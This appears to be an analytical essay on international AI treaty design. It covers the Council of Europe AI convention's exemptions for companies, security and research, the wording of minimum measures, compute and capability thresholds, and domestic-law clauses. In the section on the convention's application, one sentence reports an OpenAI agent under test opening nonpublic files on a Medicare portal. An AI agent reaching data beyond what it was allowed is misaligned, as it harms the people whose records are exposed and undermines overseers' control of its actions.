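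The talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. They wanted countries to opt in to covering companies, while the EU proposed letting countries opt out. SIIA, an association of American technology companies, warned in its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) that the treaty would constrain American lawmakers and expose American firms to discrimination by European states. Its example was the Digital Markets Act, which is a law of the EU, not the Council of Europe. According to the National Law Review, the Europeans wanted the United States, which has the leading AI companies, to join, but feared that exempting those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

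The drafting group settled the matter in March by requiring every party to declare what it would do about companies. There is no default, so this is strictly neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. Ævarsdóttir complains that the full committee received the compromise too late for meaningful debate.

The Council of Europe's zero draft contained no general exemption for national security. A party could restrict certain rights, such as the right to have a person review an AI system's decision, if its law provided for this and the restriction was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". The government would have had to justify each restriction. The July 2023 draft allowed restrictions on all the convention's principles, but only where a party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. In December the negotiators had four options. One was a self-judging clause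 that would have let a party take whatever measures "it determines are necessary". Another required restrictions to be necessary for protecting "essential" security interests.

The final wording mostly follows a third option, from December, under which a party need not apply the convention to security activities. That option covered AI used "to protect essential national security interests". The final text drops "essential" and covers activities "related to the protection of" national security interests. A government could claim that this includes a program that schedules an intelligence agency's cleaners, even though the program protects no essential interest. The December option also exempted security activities only "if" they complied with international law, while the final text exempts them "with the understanding that" they do. Under "if", a party that broke human rights law would have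 lost the exemption. The new phrase may express only a shared assumption, although another party could argue that it is also a condition.

Both the zero draft and the final text of the treaty exclude defence, but the final exclusion is broader. The zero draft excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense", whereas the final text excludes "matters relating to national defence", which need not involve any particular use of a system. The final text borrows this sentence from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

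Only the research clause became somewhat stricter towards the end of the drafting. The zero draft expressly covered research. The July 2023 draft excluded it unless someone tested or used a system in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In December, one proposal would have covered research again, and another would have exempted any research that complied with a party's own law. The final text limits the exclusion to systems "not yet made available for use", so the treaty covers further research on a released model.

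### What the final clauses require

The Council of Europe (2024) published the adopted text together with an Explanatory Report. The report gives the drafters' shared understanding of many phrases, but it is not an authoritative interpretation. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. According to the Explanatory Report, this includes authorities at every level, from municipalities to supranational bodies, and companies that work for them under contract (Council of Europe, 2024).

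Chapters II to VI set out the duties but leave much of their content to each government, even for public authorities. A party must have measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, document the systems that could significantly affect human rights, and let affected people complain. The measures must also require testing before first use where appropriate. A party may adopt new measures or keep old ones, and administrative guidance can be enough.

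For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. The party declares whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a party must do more than acknowledge a risk, but it may use voluntary measures and does not necessarily need new legislation. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two choices, since both let the state choose the means. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that neither the convention nor the report explains what the other measures could be. A government that relied on its companies' promises to test their own models could at least argue that it had complied.

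Article 3(2) says that a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security activities, so a party may still choose to do so. The exemption covers an activity only as far as it relates to national security. If an agency uses one system both to find foreign spies and to process visa applications, the convention still covers the visa processing. It also covers ordinary police work. Article 3(4), by contrast, excludes defence from the convention for all parties and without conditions, though other international law still applies to armies.

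Article 34 permits only one reservation, available to federal states at signature or ratification. Under Article 33, such a state can accept the convention's obligations in keeping with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states or provinces. The convention must still apply to the central government. Where a matter belongs to the provinces and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government only has to inform them of the relevant provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage action. In Canada, for instance, education is a provincial responsibility. If Canada made the reservation and a province then let its schools grade pupils by AI without any safeguards, the federal government could meet its duty by writing to the province. The clause was a late addition, and the December 2023 draft had only a heading for it.

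The convention bans all other reservations, but governments had less need of them once Article 3 contained most of what they might have reserved. The declaration on companies is looser than a reservation in one respect. A state must make a reservation when it joins, but it can amend its declaration at any time, and the Council of Europe's final text does not require amendments to be stricter. A party that had promised to apply every chapter to its companies could later switch to "other appropriate measures". The other parties would be notified and could discuss the change at their conference, but they could not block it.

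### One model from training to the army

Suppose the convention is in force and a company trains a frontier model in a country whose government has chosen "other appropriate measures" for the private sector.

The research exclusion in Article 3(3) applies during training because the model is not yet available for use. The training run is therefore outside the treaty, however much compute it uses. The company does not have to report anything, but the government still has a general duty under Article 25 to exchange relevant information with other parties, including about risks that have arisen in research, though only "as appropriate".

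If the company then tests the model internally with invented data on an isolated server, the exclusion still applies. Under the proviso in Article 3(3), however, the treaty covers testing done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Letting the model read real patients' files would surely qualify. Giving an autonomous agent access to the internet probably would too, since one OpenAI agent under test opened nonpublic files on a Medicare portal. But because the company is a private actor, the testing would fall only under Article 3(1)(b), and the government might address the risk with a voluntary code. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies if the company's own engineers use the model for months before releasing it, because the convention does not define "made available for use" and a developer could argue that internal use does not count.

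Next, the company supplies the model to a social affairs ministry, which uses it to check benefit claims. Article 3(1)(a) now applies. The state must have risk management in place, document the system if it could significantly affect claimants' rights, and give claimants enough information to contest a decision. It must also apply the same rules to the company insofar as the company runs the system for the ministry. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds that the design and development of a system released after research should in principle comply as well. The ministry may therefore have to ask how the company trained the model, even though training has finished. If the country's intelligence service uses the same model to look for spies, Article 3(2) lets the government exempt that use from the convention.

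Once the company supplies the model to the army, Article 3(4) excludes the army's use of it from the convention. Under the zero draft, this military use would have been the only stage outside the treaty. The adopted convention requires the most when a public authority uses a model and the least while a company trains and tests it. An agreement on frontier AI that copied Article 3 would therefore miss the stage at which the incidents of July 2026 occurred.

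### What the critics objected to

Stoyanova reviewed the published drafts and found that the negotiators had lowered the concrete level of protection. They removed direct regulation of companies, as well as individual rights that the zero draft gave to people affected by AI, including access to records and human review of decisions. The zero draft also banned some practices, such as social scoring that determines access to essential services. The final text requires each party only to "assess the need" for a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

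Stoyanova's comparison is convincing evidence of the direction of change, but weaker evidence of what states gave up, because the zero draft was the chair's opening proposal and no government had accepted it. She also argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, and that the convention still requires states to protect people from harm by companies.

Ævarsdóttir calls the arrangement for companies "à la carte" and would have accepted an opt-out instead, under strict conditions. An opt-out would have exempted a reluctant minority of states, while the convention applied in full to companies in the others. She thought it was unrealistic to reopen the bargain, so she asked European governments to choose full application in their declarations. She was less willing to compromise on security. The European Convention on Human Rights already covers security measures and requires them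 to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, so she saw no reason for a blanket exemption in a treaty meant to apply the same rights to AI. She also noticed that parties must report on how they treat companies, but not on how they use the security exemption.

In April 2024 the Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed deleting the defence clause and replacing the security clause with a power to restrict the convention where necessary. The governments adopted the text a month later without either change.

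Civil society groups made similar objections. ARTICLE 19's coalition statement *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs* asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security. Babická and Giacomin were concerned about the research exclusion because it prevents an early check and may let developers build systems that violate human rights by design. They also report that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for security and defence, in line with the EU's AI Act. The United States and its allies were therefore not solely responsible for the exemptions.

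The best argument came in a letter to the US secretary of state, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. The letter said that if American law was the difficulty, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. An exemption for one state lowers only that state's obligations, whereas a choice open to all parties lets any of them do less, including those that would have accepted the stricter rule.

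### Five signatures from outside Europe

Defenders of the convention reply that a looser text could attract states from other continents. Ævarsdóttir partly agrees, accepting that the treaty had to accommodate different legal traditions and counting its global reach among its main benefits. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness, but he too sees promise in its openness to other countries. This flexibility also appeals to governments in Europe. North Macedonia's justice minister singled it out for praise when the country signed in May 2026, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

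The signatures support the reply. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: 15 members of the Council of Europe, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. All five governments that reportedly threatened in January 2024 to stay away, including Britain's, have signed. It is impossible to know whether they were bluffing, but the Europeans got the result they wanted after the concession. But six of the eleven outside states in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed.

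The ratifications do not support it so far. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it counts only towards the five. At least three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention cannot enter into force or bind anyone before February 2027.

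American ratification looks especially unlikely. Before the text was final, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* said it was doubtful that the Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty, whatever the negotiators conceded on companies. The Biden administration signed in September 2024, but President Trump has since rejected international control of AI at the UN General Assembly. The Europeans therefore changed the treaty for all parties to win over the United States, which will probably not ratify it.

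Two years is a short time for a treaty, and the other outside signatories may still ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database lists only three declarations so far, and they differ. Norway has promised to apply Chapters II to VI to its companies in full. The EU has made the same promise, but says it will do this by applying the AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be. The remaining signatories may wait until they ratify to make their declarations, and none of the federal states among them has yet made the reservation on its provinces or constituent states.

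Ævarsdóttir had expected every Council of Europe member that ratified to choose full application. Ukraine's declaration suggests that she was too optimistic, although Ukraine has not ratified and could still amend it. Ukraine was the first state to use the flexibility for companies that the United States and its allies had demanded, but reports of that demand do not mention Ukraine.

She also hoped that reporting and peer pressure would make the convention stricter over time. Each party must report within two years of joining, and the conference of the parties can make non-binding recommendations about the reports. Under Article 28 of the final text, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any state that joins because of the exemptions can veto their removal.

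## Minimum measures: setting a floor every party must meet

The Council of Europe's convention obliges each party to address the risks of companies' AI systems but lets it choose how. The drafters could have left governments much of that choice and still named a few things that all of them had to do. A minimum measure is an action that every party must take at least, while remaining free to do more. A treaty might oblige each party to make developers report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance, and let any party demand reports on smaller runs too. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the unit of training compute, and 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros.)

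A uniform rule, by contrast, forbids parties from being either stricter or laxer than the rule. When two ships meet head-on, the international collision regulations require each to turn to starboard, and a country that ordered its ships to do something it thought more cautious would cause accidents. A target sets an outcome to aim for, such as independent evaluation of nine in ten frontier models by 2030, and a party that misses it has not necessarily broken the treaty. A best-efforts duty only requires a party to try. Frontier AI has little need for uniform rules, because strict supervision in one country rarely endangers the others. Insofar as it is a weakest-link problem, it needs a floor above what the least careful party already does, because a lower floor would not change any party's behaviour.

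### Conduct, result and the choice of verb

A duty of result obliges a state to achieve an outcome, whereas a duty of conduct obliges it to take reasonable steps. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct. It found Serbia in breach because Serbia had made no use of its influence, and it did not ask whether an effort would have succeeded.

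If a company secretly completes a training run that a treaty bans, its government is in breach of a duty of result, however carefully it inspected. To establish a breach of a duty of conduct, the other parties must show that the government was careless, which means examining its licences, inspections and budgets. Governments usually accept only duties of conduct for what private companies do, since they cannot watch all of them. That is fair to a diligent state, but it doesn't make a system that escapes inspection any less dangerous. A duty of result, however, gives a government a reason not to look for secret runs, because it is in breach as soon as it discovers one.

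The verb usually shows how much a party has promised. Here is the same reporting duty in four versions.

| Wording | What a party has to do | When it is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| "shall require developers to report" | Make reporting compulsory | Developers may lawfully stay silent |
| "shall endeavour to require" | Make a genuine attempt | It made no serious attempt |
| "shall, as appropriate, require" | Judge in good faith whether and how to require reports | It ignored the question or judged in bad faith |
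| "should require" | Nothing, legally | Never |

Treaties also use "undertakes", which is as binding as "shall" even though it sounds milder. In the Bosnian case, the court read it as a formal promise.

Governments take the difference between "shall" and "should" seriously. In December 2015, shortly before the adoption of the Paris Agreement on climate change, American officials noticed that under the draft, developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts. A binding duty would probably have needed the US Senate's approval. The secretariat changed the word to "should" and read the change out among technical corrections, and the conference adopted the text by consensus.

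Binding language such as "shall" achieves little if it is attached to the wrong duty. Under the Paris Agreement, each party "shall" prepare a national climate plan and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but has no duty to achieve it. An AI treaty could likewise provide that every party "shall maintain a national strategy on frontier AI". This would be binding, but it would not require any party to supervise training runs.

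### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on frontier AI on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. All four would make sensible minimum measures in a treaty.

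The signatories, however, wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement these layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that vets foreign investment argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could prove a breach. The companies used "will" only once, to promise to meet regularly and set standards. Even "will" might not be enough between governments, since British practice keeps "shall" for treaties and uses "will" in non-binding memoranda.

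The wording is a little firmer than this criticism suggests. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' closing line that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* finds the companies' commitments explicit and clear, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company that broke its public promise. The closing line might help the agency in such a case, but it would still have to show what the company had failed to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, pass an easy test and claim to have kept its word. A treaty would therefore have to settle who audits and against what standard, as well as change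 "should" to "shall".

### A floor that states may exceed

The 1994 TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, is an example of a floor. Article 1.1 allows members to give more protection than the agreement requires, without obliging them to, and lets them choose how to implement it within their own legal systems. The minimum requirements are often precise. For example, Article 33 requires patents to last at least 20 years from the filing date.

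The United States brought a WTO complaint against Canada over its older patents, which lasted 17 years from the date of grant. Canada argued that this was equivalent in practice to the minimum in the TRIPS agreement, which is 20 years from filing. In 2000 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because some of these patents expired less than 20 years after filing, and Canada changed its law the following year. The judges had to do little more than compare dates to find the breach. Canada might well have won if the treaty had only required members to "address" the duration of patents.

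An AI treaty could likewise set an exact minimum and let states choose how to meet it and whether to go further. The tribunal would be harder to copy, since states accepted it as part of a much larger trade bargain.

### Floors in the published proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft, now mainly of historical interest. It would have each state prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to make developers show that they followed "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The draft gives audits and risk assessments only as examples, so two states could adopt very different rules and both comply. Article XI lets states regulate smaller systems or use other criteria, such as benchmark performance, so the whole draft sets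 a floor.

Miotti's draft contains a firm ban but much weaker provisions for verifying it. Parties would report their own large concentrations of chips. On outside inspectors, each party only "recognizes the need" for a protocol and undertakes to negotiate one in good faith. The draft also commits parties to negotiate on a verification agency and on ending the AI arms race, in wording that closely follows Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI obliges states to bring disarmament talks to a conclusion, but the nuclear powers still have their arsenals, and negotiations on a verification agency could take as long.

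The draft's definition of FLOP also leaves a gap. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster. On a literal reading, a developer could complete an enormous training run that counts as hardly any FLOP. The duty to perform in good faith ought to rule out that reading, but minimum measures should not have to depend on that duty.

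Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed similar thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prohibits new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Unlike Miotti's ban, this one leaves existing systems in use. Miotti's draft would have outlawed two models that anyone can download: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

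Scher and colleagues also propose a means of enforcement, which Miotti left to later talks. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a typical rate in training, an owner outside the system could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

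*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a less restrictive design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Because training continues unless an institute objects, more governments might accept this floor, but it also depends heavily on the institutes' willingness to stop a project that their own government may be counting on.

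The threshold varies greatly between proposals. Scholefield and colleagues observe that the proposed treaties generally set it lower than laws and bills do.

| Text | Duties begin (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Main duty between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | Developers show that they follow safeguards |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
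| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | None | Reports to the government |

The highest starting point is 100,000 times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and choose a low number out of caution. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from the same institute, calls its own thresholds guesses and suggests that they might not belong in the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Parties can change such details without amending the treaty, but a state that ratifies it before they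 are set does not know what it has agreed to do.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* for constraints on both development and deployment that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP could pass this demanding test if inspectors can see the chips, but a requirement for "appropriate safeguards" could not.

### How a fixed compute floor decays

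A compute threshold, unlike a twenty-year patent term, becomes less strict over time because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP could do at the start. The table shows this equivalent for assumed improvements of threefold and sixfold a year, along with the threshold that would keep the ban as strict as it was on the first day, which is 10²⁴ divided by *g*ᵗ.

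| Years | What 10²⁴ can do, threefold | What 10²⁴ can do, sixfold | Equally strict threshold, threefold | Equally strict threshold, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years at the sixfold rate, a lawful training run just under the ban's threshold could produce a model that would have needed more than 200 times the permitted compute when the treaty began. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the threshold to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level at which Scher and colleagues start monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips could perform that much computation in about eight days. A ban that stayed equally strict would soon apply to universities and small firms, and inspectors would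 have far more places to visit.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Some of these models advanced the frontier, yet a treaty with the 2023 executive order's threshold would have missed them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what 10²⁶ can do today in about four years at the slower of the assumed rates, or about two and a half at the faster.

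Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion about the law. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors' because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because companies seldom ask for rules they expect to affect them most.

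The figures' implications for a treaty are less clear. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered most models but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that the important question is how much the dangerous capabilities need. He is right that a treaty could still work if they need far more than a secret project can assemble. But the amount needed falls every year, so his point supports acting early rather than trusting the number.

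The calculation is only a rough guide. It may be too pessimistic, because some improvements may help large runs more than small ones, and because Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the decay if the restrictions hold. It may equally be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. A constant rate cannot capture that acceleration, and McCandlish expects faster progress as AI systems take over more research.

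Frequent reviews reduce the problem. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least every year, and the threshold would weaken by a factor of three to six in that time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the loss to a factor of about 1.2 to 1.35. But a duty to review the threshold doesn't oblige the parties to change it. If lowering it takes consensus, a party that wants a weaker treaty can get one by withholding agreement while the threshold loses force. A schedule that lowered the threshold automatically unless the parties agreed to stop would instead give the veto to those that want it lowered.

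In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a floor that doesn't use a compute threshold. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing ones. A treaty based on this proposal would have to define the permitted chips in technical terms, and its minimum measure would apply to a few factories.

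### Compute triggers and capability triggers

A duty needs a trigger, the fact that makes it take effect. Training compute is a popular trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before a run starts, and because the chips are scarce enough for others to track. A capability trigger would apply the duty to any model that can do certain dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Capability is much closer to what governments care about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a training ban that depended on capability would take effect only after the training it was meant to prevent.

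Testing is also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably alter a model's results, and that evaluators cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Righetti would therefore run trials with novices. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would rather require developers to produce positive evidence of safety. Because so many test results are inconclusive, the burden of proof could matter more than the threshold.

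States would also have to agree on the test. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set their own capability thresholds, without a common benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale for AI capability has equal steps and that every benchmark measures something merely related to capability. The unequal steps are a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but they matter less for a trigger, which only has to separate models above a line from those below it. The second point applies fully to a trigger, because developers could train a model to stay below the line on the benchmark and still improve it in ways that matter.

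In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure between the two. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, can make a model far more capable without changing the loss. By his figures, reported by IT之家, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876) before its o3 (loss 0.902), even though o3 scored higher on an index of capabilities, at 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

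Compute thresholds have the same weakness if they count only the first stage of training. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to include later training and the compute a model uses when it answers. If a treaty doesn't specify what to include, each party can choose the count that suits its developers.

Using both kinds of trigger is sensible, and several proposals do so. Scholefield and colleagues treat compute as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recommends agreed capability thresholds that would trigger tests before deployment, and compute-based inspections for only the most capable systems. Its capability trigger is slightly circular, because someone has to test a model to learn whether it must be tested, and it would again miss accidents during training.

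The reach of a minimum measure depends heavily on whether its triggers are joined by "and" or "or". If a duty applies only to models that are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP *and* have a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid it by staying below either threshold. The rule would then gradually cover fewer dangerous models as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them. If the triggers are joined by *or*, the capability test can still catch those models, but somebody has to screen models below the compute threshold, which takes more work.

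A treaty could also impose duties on developers instead of on individual training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a laboratory's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. A treaty could require these figures from every company that uses more than a set amount of compute a year. Because the threshold would apply to a company's total compute, splitting a large run into smaller ones would not avoid the requirement.

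### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum standards fear that governments will stop at the minimum. In American debates, the fear is partly about preemption, in which federal law displaces stricter state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed five elements for AI legislation, and thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents them as a floor and opposes broad preemption. A treaty does not displace stricter national law unless its text says so, and a clause like Miotti's Article XI removes any doubt.

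Trade law can require a country to justify rules stricter than an international standard. In 1995 the international food standards body voted to set safe levels for hormone residues in beef. The European Community kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, and the United States complained to the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that Europe could choose a higher level of protection than the international standard, but that it had failed to base its ban on a proper risk assessment, as the rules required. An international AI standard could have the same effect if trade rules applied to foreign AI services. The AI treaty could protect stricter countries by stating that stricter safety measures are compatible with it, although a trade tribunal might not treat that statement as decisive.

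Political pressure is harder to prevent through drafting. A company facing a stricter national bill can reply that it already meets the international standard, and legislators may agree. TRIPS suggests that this need not happen, since many countries went well above its floor. But they often did so because the United States and the European Union asked for it in trade agreements, which benefited American and European drug companies and film studios. A country that exceeds an AI floor burdens its own developers while everyone shares the added safety, so it has less reason to go further.

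A minimum standard can discourage only those states that would otherwise have exceeded it, and it raises standards in states that would have done less. If safety depends on the least careful developer, raising the lowest standards matters far more. The concern that a minimum will become a ceiling is strongest for a low compute threshold that nobody revises, because companies could keep citing the international standard long after it stopped covering their most capable models.

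## Exemptions for constitutions and domestic law

A government that accepts a minimum measure may find that its constitution forbids part of it. The United States, for example, could not simply let foreign inspectors into a company's data centre on demand, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Treaty drafters have dealt with such conflicts for decades, usually by adding a phrase such as "in accordance with its constitutional processes" or "subject to domestic law". The first phrase leaves the duty intact, but the second lets a party cancel it by passing a statute.

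### Process, constitution and ordinary law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Under this implementation clause, each state decides whether its parliament passes a statute or a ministry issues a decree, but its obligations stay the same. If parliament rejects the bill, the state is in breach, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its domestic law as a justification.

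The United States has broken a treaty duty in this way. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the country had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The American constitution did not forbid such a review. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind Texas without an act of Congress. Congress did not pass one, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

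A constitutional exemption limits the duty itself. The 1988 UN drug trafficking convention requires each party to make possession of drugs for personal use a crime, but only "subject to its constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". A party whose constitutional principles or basic legal concepts rule out the offence has no duty to create it. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a party from using domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, then has no effect because there is no failure to justify. The party must still interpret its constitution in good faith.

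A domestic-law clause allows a broader exemption than a constitutional one. Article 36(2) of the 1961 drug convention, which covers conspiracy and similar offences, is subject to "the constitutional limitations of a Party, its legal system and domestic law". Read literally, this clause would let any statute release a party. The United Nations commentary on the 1988 convention says that the phrase was hard to interpret, and that the official commentary on the 1961 text took it to mean only basic legal principles and widely applied concepts. The 1988 conference dropped the words "domestic law", although some delegations disliked the new version.

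Suppose an AI treaty says that each party "shall, subject to its domestic law, require developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP". A country ratifies it, and its parliament later passes a trade secrets act that lets developers keep their use of compute confidential. The country no longer has to require the reports, even though it has not withdrawn from the treaty, made a reservation or broken any rule. The other parties could argue bad faith, but they would have to show that parliament passed the act to escape the treaty, and most such acts have some legitimate purpose.

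Article XX(d) of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade permits measures needed to enforce domestic laws only if those laws are "not inconsistent with the provisions of this Agreement". A country therefore cannot use this exemption to justify a measure by passing a law that itself breaks the agreement.

| Clause | Example | If a statute conflicts with the duty | If the constitution conflicts with the duty |
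|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation clause | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | The party must change the statute | The party is in breach unless it amends the constitution |
| Constitutional exemption | 1988 drug convention, Article 3(2) | The party must change the statute, unless it expresses a basic legal concept | No duty, as far as the conflict extends |
| Domestic-law clause | 1961 drug convention, Article 36(2), read literally | No duty | No duty |

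### A defect in the consent itself

Article 46 of the Vienna Convention covers cases where a government had no authority to join a treaty. The state can invalidate its consent on this ground only if joining was a manifest violation of a fundamental rule of its internal law. A violation is manifest if any state acting normally and in good faith would have noticed it.

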